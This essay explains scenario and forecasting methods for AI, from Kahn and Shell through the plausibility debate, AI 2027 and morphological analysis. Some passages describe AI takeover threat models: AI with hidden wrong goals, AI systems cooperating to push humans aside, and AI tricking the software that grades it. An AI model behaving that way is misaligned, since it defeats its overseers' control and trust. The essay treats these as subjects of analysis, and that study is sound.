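# Scenario methods for forecasting AI when capabilities may jump

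## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

A scenario describes a sequence of events, with their causes, that leads from the present to one possible future. Military planners began writing scenarios in the 1950s, the oil company Shell took up the method around 1970, and research groups and governments now write scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI). A forecast states what will happen, or when, with a probability attached. In August 2026, for example, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, gave a 60% chance that by January 2030 AI will be able to take over the coding work of a leading AI company, provided that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. People can check that forecast in 2030. They write scenarios to describe what the probability alone leaves out: how the world would get there, who would decide what along the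 way, and what to watch for in the meantime.

A trend is a regular change in a measured quantity over time, such as the growth of training compute, the amount of computation a developer uses to build an AI model. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI put this growth at four- to fivefold a year for frontier models in 2024, a finding cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research institute RAND. Three more years of it would multiply training compute by 64 to 125. The forces that keep a trend going are its drivers, which here are mostly investment, chip production and energy. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists limits on all three as reasons why the growth might slow.

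To turn a trend in compute into a story about AI, someone has to supply a causal path, the chain of causes by which present conditions would lead to a later state. In one such path, more compute produces models that can finish longer programming jobs. AI companies give those jobs to the models, so their researchers can test more ideas each month. The extra experiments lead to better training methods, and eventually a model is good enough to do AI research itself, choosing the experiments as well as programming them.

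Readers can dispute each link in that chain. One is that AI speeds up the engineers who build it. Epoch AI looked at 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates for a single contributor's work in a day added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. This supports the link only loosely. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

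A writer turns the path into a scenario by adding dates, people and choices. For example, a company's directors might have to decide in 2028 whether its models may run experiments without a human checking each one. That decision is a branch point, where two scenarios with a shared past separate.

Each date or decision added to a scenario lowers the probability that the whole scenario will happen. If a path has five steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole path has a chance of about 33%. A detailed scenario will therefore nearly always be improbable as a whole, even when its author has thought well about every step, and its overall probability is a poor guide to whether it was worth writing.

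Not everyone uses the word this way. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, note that scenario scholars admit to considerable confusion about what a scenario is. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) objects to applying the term to any description of an alternative future and would reserve it for stories. In most of the classifications Hughes reviewed, a scenario describes a sequence of events over time rather than an isolated end state.

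### Origins at RAND and Shell

The scenario method comes from planning for nuclear war. Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND wrote out alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, these scenarios convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some of them desirable. Kahn's scenarios read much like the synopsis of a play or film. They suited a subject with almost no history to extrapolate from, and Kahn later recommended using scenarios as artificial case histories for such subjects.

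Later writers quote the definition in *The Year 2000*, the 1967 book by Kahn and Anthony Wiener. As Aligica reports in *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios*, they defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that serve for "focusing attention on causal processes and decision-points". The definition does not mention likelihood. In the book's chapter on method, which survives as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn and Wiener state that a scenario is not a predictive device. They do ask that it start from a reasonable version of the present, and that the people in it behave as analysts or policymakers would expect. But they also say that analysts should not confine themselves to the most plausible course, because "History is likely to write scenarios that most observers would find implausible".

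The same tension appears in Kahn and Wiener's paper in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), which applied the approach to the rest of the century. They extended thirteen long-running trends, such as urbanization, rising literacy and the accumulation of scientific knowledge, into what they called a surprise-free projection. Simply continuing past trends gave a world population of 7.2 billion in 2000, while their projection, which took account of the theory and evidence behind expectations at the time, gave 6.4 billion. They built a "standard world" and eight variations around this projection. Kahn and Wiener also judged that hardly anyone in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of the large events of the following third of a century, and they conceded that it would be very surprising for a third of a century to pass without many surprises.

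Shell adopted scenarios because it had stopped trusting its forecasts. Pierre Wack, who ran the company's business environment division from 1971 to 1981, describes the change in *Scenarios* (1985). In 1965 Shell had introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Longer-range studies then suggested that the oil market would shift from a buyers' to a sellers' market, a change the system could not represent. An early trial in France combined two uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether the government would liberalize the oil trade, into four scenarios. Managers could not use them, and Wack thought the exercise had only quantified uncertainties that everyone already recognized.

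It helped Shell's planners to work out which parts of the future were already settled. Wack gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows it has fallen can say that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, then at Allahabad, and some days later at Benares. The planners looked for the equivalent in oil. They compared each exporting country's reserves with its ability to spend more oil income productively, and found none with plenty of both. The countries with the most oil to spare therefore had little reason to keep pumping more, while demand for imports was about to climb faster than before. The planners concluded that prices would rise sharply.

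In September 1972 Shell's planners showed top management one family of scenarios with a disruption in supply and another without. The second family included a "three-miracles" scenario, which laid out what would have to go right for business to continue as usual. This scenario matched the managers' existing plans, but it was far-fetched. One of the miracles was finding the necessary reserves in every oil province at once. Shell's own staff put the chance at 30% for any single province, but very small for all of them together. (Three independent chances of 30% multiply to less than 3%.)

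The scenarios had put the oil shock in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. Aligica writes that Shell was ready, but Wack reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centers were really acting on them. Wack also led the team whose work he describes. Still, the account is decent evidence that analyzing causes can reveal a break that extrapolation would miss, though weaker evidence that the analysis will get the date right or change what people do.

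### Three purposes

People write scenarios to predict, to test plans, or to recommend a course of action. It helps to know which purpose a scenario has, because it can fail at one and still succeed at another.

According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's scenario practice was never really about predicting the future. Some AI scenarios are meant as predictions. The AI Futures Project wrote its April 2025 scenario, AI 2027, as a concrete account of how its authors thought things would go. One of them describes the procedure as writing down a detailed trajectory, waiting to see whether events roughly follow it, and then adjusting expectations to be faster or slower. Kahn and Wiener had disclaimed using scenarios this way. This use is attractive because a detailed scenario gives outsiders a lot to check, so its authors cannot easily explain away a miss.

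To test a strategy, a planner needs several scenarios but doesn't have to believe any of them. Shell asked its larger operating companies to test their strategies against two of the disruption scenarios, with a milder one as a check. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, argues for doing the same in AI governance because forecasting has done badly there. Experts disagree widely, their answers change with the wording of the question, and in a 2019 tournament on AI progress the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument from defense planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

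Scenario planning still requires some forecasting. Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely. But they can use the scenarios to find out which probabilities affect their choice. If a safety policy works whether AI starts doing AI research in five years or in twenty, they can adopt it without first settling the date.

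A scenario can also describe a future its authors want and a way to reach it. In the discussions in *Toward the Year 2000*, the oceanographer Roger Revelle used carbon dioxide to distinguish this approach from two others. One can project carbon dioxide levels from statistics alone. One can form hypotheses about how the gas will affect temperatures, which depend on causes that scientists only partly understand. Or one can ask what climate people would like and what they would need to do to keep it. AI 2040: Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, takes the third approach. The fair test of such a scenario is whether its path was feasible and its goal was good, not whether governments followed it.

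### Measures of AI progress

Scenarios about AI lean on a handful of measures.

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI models. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them.
- The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. It comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models, and as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it measures how difficult the tasks are and not how long an AI can work unattended.
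- Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data, so that a method which halves the compute needed for a given capability counts the same as twice the compute.
- Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company.
- The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The 60% forecast above is about this milestone.
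- Takeoff is the period of capability growth from full automation of coding to AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Usage varies a little: METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) starts the clock later, at an AI that surpasses human researchers.

### The problem of sudden jumps

Readers find a scenario credible when they can trace it, step by step, to things they can already observe, which for AI are mostly trends. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a steady exponential rise in time horizons, with growth over 2025 in line with the earlier rate. A writer whose scenario has AI completing week-long tasks after a certain number of months can cite that trend as support.

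A jump, or discontinuity, is a change in the level of a measured capability far larger than its earlier trend predicted for that date. It breaks the connection between events in a scenario. Suppose a scenario allows two years for companies and governments to work out how far to trust AI with research, but a new model arrives early with the abilities the scenario expected at the end of those two years. The decisions that were supposed to come first have not been made, so everything later in the scenario depends on events that did not happen. A very large jump would also be hard to measure, since METR has warned since May 2026 that its task suite gives unreliable results for time horizons above 16 hours.

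Shell's planners had an easier task than AI forecasters in one respect, because the causes of the oil price jump had built up for years in quantities they could look up, such as reserves and import volumes. Training compute is somewhat similar, since it shows up early in chip orders and data centers. But how compute translates into capability is much less well understood, and a better training method could raise capability sharply with no warning in the compute figures. Sarma and colleagues therefore ask for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends.

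A scenario without capability jumps is a surprise-free projection, which Kahn and Wiener themselves did not expect to come true. But a writer who includes a jump has to give a believable cause for an event that the trend gave no reason to expect at that date.

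## Possible, plausible and probable futures

People who study the future commonly sort futures into possible, plausible and probable ones. A possible future contradicts no known fact or law. A plausible future is one that someone can connect to the present by a credible causal path, and a probable future is one that is likely to happen. It is possible that AI will take over all the world's office work within a week, since no law of nature forbids it, but nobody can describe how that would happen. An agreement between the United States and China to stop training larger AI models for five years is plausible, because governments have agreed to limit weapons before, though few people would expect it. AI companies will probably use more training compute next year than they did this year.

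Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. Futurists usually draw this as a cone with its tip at the present. The cone widens over time because more can happen in twenty years than in one. Probable futures fill the middle, with plausible futures around them and merely possible ones toward the edge. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, traces the classes to a 1978 article by Henchey, which also included preferable futures, the ones people want. Charles Taylor used the term "cone of plausibility" in a 1990 publication of the US Army War College, and in 1994 Hancock and Bezold drew Henchey's classes as a cone.

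Voros, an Australian futurist, has since added more classes. The projected future is the single one that results from extending the present, while preposterous futures are those people refuse to consider. Voros also counts a future as possible if it depends on knowledge nobody has yet, giving warp drive as an example. This standard is looser than consistency with known laws, but the difference rarely matters for AI. For example, a much better way of training models would require new knowledge but wouldn't break any law of physics.

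Voros treats the classes as judgments that people make in the present and that change over time. The Moon landing moved through most of them, from preposterous to projected, before it happened. A jump in AI capability could force planners to reclassify many futures at once, because a single new model can provide a missing capability that a whole group of scenarios depends on.

The cone works better for single events than for scenarios. It may well be probable that a leading AI company will automate its coding by 2030, but a month-by-month story of how that happens will be improbable. Planners who kept only probable scenarios would have to discard every detailed one, so they ask for plausible scenarios instead. However, in *Understanding "plausibility"*, Urueña (2019) found no consensus on what the word means or how to apply it.

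### Four meanings of "plausible"

In AI 2027, AI takes about a year to go from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, describes the sequence in AXRP's August 2026 podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. People disagree about whether a one-year takeoff is plausible, partly because they use "plausible" in at least four ways.

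Some people call an event plausible when its probability is above a threshold, say 5%. A forecaster who gives a one-year takeoff a 20% chance will call it plausible, one who gives it 1% will not, and both can see exactly where they disagree. But the answer also depends on how finely someone describes the event. Suppose a forecaster gives a 12% chance to a takeoff lasting between 6 and 18 months. If someone divides that range into twelve one-month bands, the bands average 1%, so most or all of them will be "implausible" although the whole range is plausible. Similarly, any exact sequence of twenty coin tosses has a chance of less than one in a million, but people easily believe that one occurred.

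Others ask whether a future is consistent with what we know and whether a known mechanism could produce it. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013) set out to separate plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability. They consider a scenario plausible enough when there is enough evidence to call it "occurrable", and they developed a set of indications for judging this, which they illustrated with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. A one-year takeoff does fairly well by this standard. The mechanism is a loop in which more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable, and engineers can already observe the early part of it when AI speeds up their coding. But the same loop could produce a ten-year takeoff if each round of improvement were smaller or if experiments had to wait for chips. Evidence for the loop therefore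 supports a takeoff of some length, but estimating that length requires measuring each link in the loop.

Planners who call a jump plausible only when they know its mechanism will miss some jumps. A new method that let AI learn continually, or learn from far less data, might raise capability sharply, but nobody can describe how such a method works before it is discovered. Planners can instead accept a more general cause that has a track record: researchers sometimes find much better methods. This makes a jump plausible at some point, though not necessarily in any given month.

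The British economist G. L. S. Shackle developed a third approach in the mid-20th century, based on surprise. People judge an outcome by asking how surprised they would be if it happened while they still saw the world as they do now. The scale runs from no surprise to astonishment. *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2016) argues that this approach justifies what scenario planners do. Shackle himself wrote to Shell's chief economist about an "essential unity" between his approach and the company's use of scenarios.

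Shackle objected to probabilities because they have to add up to 100%. Suppose a planner gives 30% to a one-year takeoff, 40% to a slower one and 30% to no takeoff, then realizes that governments might stop a takeoff partway through. The planner has to take the new outcome's probability from the other three, even if nothing has made them harder to believe. On Shackle's scale, all four can have zero surprise. The standard reply is to reserve some probability for "something else" from the start. Shackle answered that this only admits the list is incomplete. That is true, but the reserve is still useful because a planner who has held back 15% can take the new outcome's probability from that instead.

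Shackle also objected that some decisions, which he called crucial, change the circumstances in which people make them, so nobody can repeat them and count how often they turn out well. A company's first decision to let AI run its research would be an example. Probabilities based on frequencies are impossible for such decisions, but people can still have degrees of belief about events that happen once. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) give the example of Greece leaving the eurozone and point out that policy decisions rest on such beliefs.

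The surprise test can classify a one-year takeoff, but the result is not very useful. Someone who follows AI closely might not be very surprised by a one-year takeoff, a ten-year takeoff or a long plateau, and the scale gives that person no way to choose among them. Surprise also fades with familiarity. Reading AI 2027 probably makes people less surprised by a one-year takeoff, but it does not change how fast AI can improve.

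Finally, "plausible" can mean convincing to an audience. *The aesthetics of story-telling as a technology of the plausible* (Eidinow and Ramirez, 2016) connects plausibility with the craft of the story. By this standard, the one-year takeoff in AI 2027 became more plausible when the writer Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, even though engaging prose is not evidence about the speed of AI research. Planners still have a reason to care whether a scenario is convincing, because managers will not change their plans in response to one they dismiss.

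Making a scenario more convincing can make it less likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares included a story of AI takeover in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they discuss their choice of story on a page of its online companion, *Why did you pick this setup?* They expect the real future to be full of strange details that readers would find hard to believe, much as a person in 1925 would have struggled to believe an accurate description of social media. They left such details out, and call the result "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

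Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reject the idea that planners must choose between plausibility and probability, and propose ways to combine them. They trace the dispute partly to cultural differences between people who build quantitative models and people who write stories. Derbyshire reports that the terms are so confused that one prominent author treats the possible as part of the probable, whereas the cone places the probable inside the possible. Combining plausibility and probability seems right for AI scenarios. A writer can first lay out the causal path, so that readers know what they are judging, and then give a rough probability for each link. The word "credible" in the definition of a plausible future has to mean something like this, or it describes only how the reader feels.

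Most people may not see much difference between "plausible" and "probable". In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) showed 264 people with university degrees diagrams of the forces behind Covid-19 deaths and house prices, and asked each person for a high and a low future value. They varied whether the values should be "surprising", "plausible" or "probable", and whether the diagram was simple or complex. The median British house cost about £264,000 at the time. With a simple diagram, the average gap between the high and low prices was about £174,000 for surprising values, £100,000 for plausible ones and £66,000 for probable ones. With a complex diagram, the gaps were about £213,000, £83,000 and £85,000.

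People who had to be surprising spread their estimates much more widely. Overall, the plausible range was slightly wider than the probable one for house prices, and there was no significant difference for Covid-19 deaths. The participants were not experts, and the experiment measured the spread of their estimates, not their quality. But it suggests that scenario workshops that ask for plausible extremes will mostly get probable ones.

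### How detail changes judged probability

The conjunction rule is that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. In AI 2027, China steals the leading company's AI model before the takeoff. A one-year takeoff that follows such a theft can be no more probable than a one-year takeoff with or without a theft.

How much each added step lowers a scenario's probability depends on how the steps are related. Ten independent steps with an 80% chance each have about an 11% chance of all happening. But the steps in an AI scenario often share causes. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is easy, each step independently has a 95% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now about 31%, almost all of it from the easy case. If a single cause decided every step,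 the whole scenario would have an 80% chance. A critic who multiplies ten such numbers may therefore greatly underestimate the scenario's probability. Multiplying is reliable only if each 80% is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened.

Most readers make the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story more probable than a bare outcome. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, and reported the results in their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Most of the participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations.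 Tversky and Kahneman also asked students a similar question. The table gives the geometric means of the estimates.

| Outcome in 1983 | Cause added in the longer version | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (forecasters) | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
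| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (students) | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

In the Polish case, forecasters gave the longer story more than three times the probability of the outcome it contained. Tversky and Kahneman think people start with an easier judgment of how likely the outcome would be if the cause had already occurred. That probability is high, and it raises their estimate for the cause and outcome together. In another of their problems, 58% of respondents thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, the share fell to 29%. This is a problem for scenario writers, who turn a list of events into a scenario by adding causal links.

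The two groups' estimates are inconsistent, so planners who get one number from a bare outcome and a larger one from a story about it cannot use both. No individual forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The longer version may also have led forecasters to consider Poland as a way for relations to break down when they otherwise would not have. If so, those who saw the short version may have underestimated the danger, and the other group's estimate may have been closer to the truth.

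Rewording the question can prevent much of the error. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist, has argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* covers the dispute in detail. Tversky and Kahneman found some of this effect themselves. In one version of the heart attack question, 65% of respondents made the error when they estimated percentages, 25% when they estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11% when they also had to estimate first how many were over 55. A reader of AI 2027 could likewise ask how many of 100 futures contain a one-year takeoff, and how many of those contain a theft first. But 100 futures are harder to picture than 100 men, so the improvement may be smaller.

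Thinking of more scenarios can distort judgment. Philip Tetlock, who studies expert predictions, asked political experts to imagine scenarios for the breakup of Canada and for the Japanese economy. According to a summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Open-minded experts on the topic lost the most accuracy. Experts with one big theory did better because they dismissed the odd scenarios.

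Canada did not break up, so any exercise that made people take a breakup more seriously was bound to lower their accuracy. The open-minded experts might have gained accuracy in a case where something surprising happened. But probabilities for competing outcomes that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens. Anyone who uses scenarios to estimate probabilities should at least check afterward that the total for competing outcomes doesn't exceed 100%.

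### The level of detail in AI 2027

AI 2027 presents a detailed scenario, and every detail makes it less likely. The team knew this, and Lifland told AXRP that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail. But detail also gives readers specific claims to disagree with, and someone who thinks a step is wrong can say what would happen instead.

For the most important points in AI 2027, such as when the takeoff happens, whether the AI ends up with the wrong goals and how far the government gets involved, the team tried to write what they thought most likely. The year 2027 was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the work began. His median had moved later by publication, though the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Moving the takeoff by a year would have meant rewriting much of the story, so they made few such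 changes. A scenario's dates can therefore lag behind its authors' beliefs.

For smaller points they chose something specific and accepted that it would probably be wrong. They listed several hypotheses about what the AI would want, then put the one they considered most likely into the story. In it, the AI comes to value for their own sake the things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalled giving this perhaps 10% or 20%. If a story had three independent details at 15% each, all three would be right about once in 300 times. (The authors did not simply pick the most likely event at every step either, because that would have left out rare events altogether.)

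This seems a reasonable way to write a scenario, but readers need to know which parts its authors would defend. AI 2027's central claim would be wrong if coding were fully automated and research then barely sped up. If the AI turned out to have different goals from those in the scenario, that would be little evidence against the rest of it.

### Predictable endpoints

Some writers argue that they can predict where events will end even though they cannot predict the path. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that their own takeover story will come true, but they argue in *Why did you pick this setup?* that an endpoint is predictable when almost all paths lead to it. Yudkowsky had already warned about detailed predictions in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks readers how many details their favorite futurist adds.

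1. Any detailed path into the future is very improbable.
2. The probability of an endpoint is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate paths that lead to it.
3. If people build AI far more capable than themselves with anything like present methods, then paths holding nearly all of the probability end in disaster.
4. So if people build such AI, disaster is very likely, although every particular story of how it happens is very unlikely.

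An outcome can be likely even when every path to it is unlikely. If 1,000 paths each have a 0.1% chance and 950 of them lead to the same outcome, that outcome has a 95% chance, though nobody could predict the path with any confidence. Similarly, nobody can say what the weather in Berlin will be on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

The argument then depends on the third premise, which Yudkowsky and Soares support partly by describing very different ways the story could start. A breakthrough might make AI much more general all at once. Progress might stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm. Or AI might improve gradually, with people patching each problem as it appears, until the AI systems could push humans aside if they worked together. Yudkowsky and Soares think all of these can end the same way, despite the difference in pace. Similarly,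 Lifland says that he and his coauthors on AI 2027 consider the bad outcome overdetermined once everyone relies on AI with the wrong goals, and that the biological weapon in the story is only one way it could happen.

The main objection to judging probability by counting scenarios is that the scenarios people imagine are not a fair sample of the possible ones. Suppose a writer invents 100 scenarios and 95 end in disaster. If all 95 depend on AI developing harmful goals that its makers fail to notice, and the chance of that is 30%, then the chance that any of the 95 happens is at most 30%. Writers also find it easier to invent scenarios that end the way they already expect, whether they are pessimists or optimists.

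The story form also biases scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman point out that scenarios favor outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan that works, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan that fails. For AI, this bias works in both directions. A company's plan for keeping control of its AI can fail in many ways that no single story will cover, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But an AI's plan for taking control can also fail in many ways, and most takeover stories follow the plan that succeeds.

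Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write an equally detailed story that ends well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically weak or unrealistically easy to align (to give the goals its makers intend). The AI 2027 team tried to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than a few months, but could not find one that seemed realistic to them. These failures are some evidence that there are few easy paths to a good outcome. The evidence is weak, though, because the people reporting these failures also decide what counts as realistic, and how easy AI is to align is itself in dispute.

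We can make the Berlin forecast without sampling imagined summers, because the northern half of the Earth tilts toward the Sun in July whatever the weather does before then. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that their own case must rest on the book's general arguments, not on the details of its story. If those arguments identify a cause that operates on nearly every path, we can predict the endpoint without any story, but if they do not, many more stories from the same writers would add very little.

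### Choosing which futures to prepare for

Planners may be able to avoid some of these disputes by choosing scenarios without first agreeing on how likely each one is, as they can when planning for a crisis over Taiwan. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments prepare for AI scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", particularly those they have prepared for least, and warn them against planning around comfortable futures that merely seem probable.

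A one-year takeoff meets this standard well. It has a known mechanism, its effects would be enormous, and it would be over before most institutions could react. Sarma and colleagues note that annual assessments of AI would be too slow if such capabilities arrived in the late 2020s. A one-year takeoff could start just after one assessment and be almost finished by the next.

Far more futures are plausible, consequential and challenging than any government can prepare for, so officials have to choose among them. Choosing still takes probabilities, but they can be rough. Suppose a plan costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if a certain event happened. The plan is worth the money if the event has more than a 1% chance, so an official who puts the chance at 5% and another who puts it at 30% can both approve it without settling their disagreement. If the plan cost $200 million,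 the chance would have to exceed 20%, and they would have to argue about the number. The threshold for taking a future seriously depends on what preparation costs and what it would save, so no single figure, such as 5%, can define a plausible future for every purpose.

Shell left probabilities out because, as Derbyshire reports, its planners found that people paid too much attention to the numbers and lost interest in futures that seemed unlikely but could do great harm. Tetlock's results show that if probabilities are collected only at the end, the scenarios will already have inflated them. It may work best to collect probabilities privately before the exercise, keep them out of the discussion, and collect them again afterward. Participants would then need to justify any large change in their estimates with a better reason than how vivid a scenario was.

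Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening gives officials little idea whether anything they do would change it. They want forecasts that depend on a choice, such as how AI development would differ under different investments or diplomatic strategies. AI 2027 suits this kind of forecast because its two endings split at a vote on whether to slow down. To use it for planning, officials would need the probability of a good outcome for each result of the vote. Lifland told AXRP that even in the slowdown ending the people in charge could not be very confident that things would go well, and that he and his co-authors put different probabilities on a good outcome.

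## Reducing many combinations to a few plausible scenarios

Officials can only choose among futures that someone has described to them, and a few uncertain factors produce more futures than anyone can describe. Ten yes-or-no questions, for example, have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Morphological analysis is a way of listing all the combinations and then cutting the list down. The Swiss-American astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it, and planners who use it to write scenarios take roughly four steps:

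1. List the factors that are both important and uncertain.
2. Give each factor a set of states that covers every case without overlap.
3. Form every combination that takes one state from each factor.
4. Strike out the combinations that cannot hold together, and group the rest into a few scenarios.

Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (2018) describes how a group working for Norway's chief of defense used the method to list the threats the country might face. The group chose four factors: who acts against Norway, with what goal, by what method and with what means. These had 4, 4, 8 and 6 states, which makes 768 combinations. Only 12 passed the consistency check, and the group sorted those into six classes, from a strategic attack down to ordinary peacetime operations by foreign forces.

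The group only had to judge 176 pairs of states, rather than read all 768 combinations, because if two states cannot occur together, every combination that contains both can be eliminated. This saves more work on larger problems. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, described the future of AI with 14 factors, which gave 15,116,544 combinations but only about 1,000 pairs of states.

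The shortcut also means that one doubtful judgement can remove many scenarios. The Norwegian group decided that no state could take control of the whole country. Russia was the only candidate, and the group thought Norway and NATO would have time to put a defense in place. This removed every scenario in which an enemy tries to overthrow the government, since that would require controlling the whole territory. As a result, a list meant to contain every possible security challenge left out the worst case. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), where Johansen works, later widened the set to cover influence operations, among other things.

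A combination of states needs an explanation of how the world got there before it becomes a scenario. Johansen sees an advantage in leaving that explanation until later. Planners who insist on tracing causes forward from present trends tend to leave out wars, which rarely follow from a trend. Morphological analysis lets them list a rare event first and look for its causes afterward. This should suit AI forecasters who worry about sudden jumps in capability, provided they include a jump among their factors.

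### The Centre for Future Generations' nine factors

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used morphological analysis to build AI scenarios for policymakers, which Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present in *Advanced AI*. The Centre says it began with 25 factors that could change large decisions, such as where to invest billions in AI, though its tables list only 22. To find factors that were as independent of one another as possible, it set aside "upstream" factors, which matter mostly because they influence other factors, and "downstream" factors, which mostly follow from others. For instance, it excluded job loss as downstream because job loss depends largely on how much AI can do without help.

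Nine factors remained, each of them either true or false:

- Useful agents: AI reliably does common office tasks of more than five steps on its own.
- Automated research: AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster.
- Guardrails: safeguards on closed models and biological design tools are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse.
- Scalable alignment: someone knows how to make AI share its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work.
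- Narrow US lead: the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- Clear front-runner: one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Powerful open-weight models: anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ operations.
- US–China rivalry: both governments have launched projects worth over $10 billion to beat each other to a decisive advantage in AI.
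- International agreement: at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have made binding limits on AI development.

Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Using only two states keeps the number down but hides differences of degree. Under the Centre's definition, research is not automated if AI makes it twice as fast, but it is automated whether AI makes it three times or a thousand times as fast.

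### Four rules and 210 combinations

The Centre gives four rules for striking out combinations. The table applies them one after another.

| Combination struck out | Reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Clear front-runner and narrow US lead, with no international agreement | The two cannot both be true | 448 |
| US–China rivalry without automated research | Governments would not see enough at stake | 336 |
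| Neither automated research nor scalable alignment | Alignment matters less if AI stays limited | 280 |
| Powerful open-weight models without adequate guardrails | Outside the chosen focus | 210 |

Readers can check the total by splitting the factors into groups so that no rule links one group to another. No rule involves useful agents, so both states of that factor remain. Three of the four combinations of open-weight models and guardrails remain, as do seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, US lead and agreement, and five of the eight combinations of automated research, alignment and rivalry. Multiplying 2, 3, 7 and 5 gives 210 combinations.

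That is 41% of the original list. According to Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, 1% to 10% usually remains, but studies of the distant future often keep far more because people can rule out little with confidence. The Centre may also have used unpublished rules, in which case fewer than 210 were left.

Three of the rules do not quite match their explanations. For example, the Centre says it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, but the rule excludes the pairing of open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, which describes the misuse it wanted to keep. Taken literally, the rule would exclude one of the Centre's own published endings, in which hackers obtain an open-weight model without its safeguards.

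The rule about the front-runner has a similar slip. Its explanation describes a narrow US lead as at least a year over China, the reverse of the Centre's own definition. The rule makes sense only under that definition, since an American company cannot be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. Even then, the rule excludes one consistent future, in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone and the US has no lead.

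The alignment rule keeps futures without automated research only if someone has solved alignment. That hardly fits the Centre's slowest scenario, in which AI systems keep learning to trick the software that grades them. The Centre probably meant to ignore alignment whenever research is not automated. All these corrections change which combinations the rules remove but not how many, so the total stays at 210.

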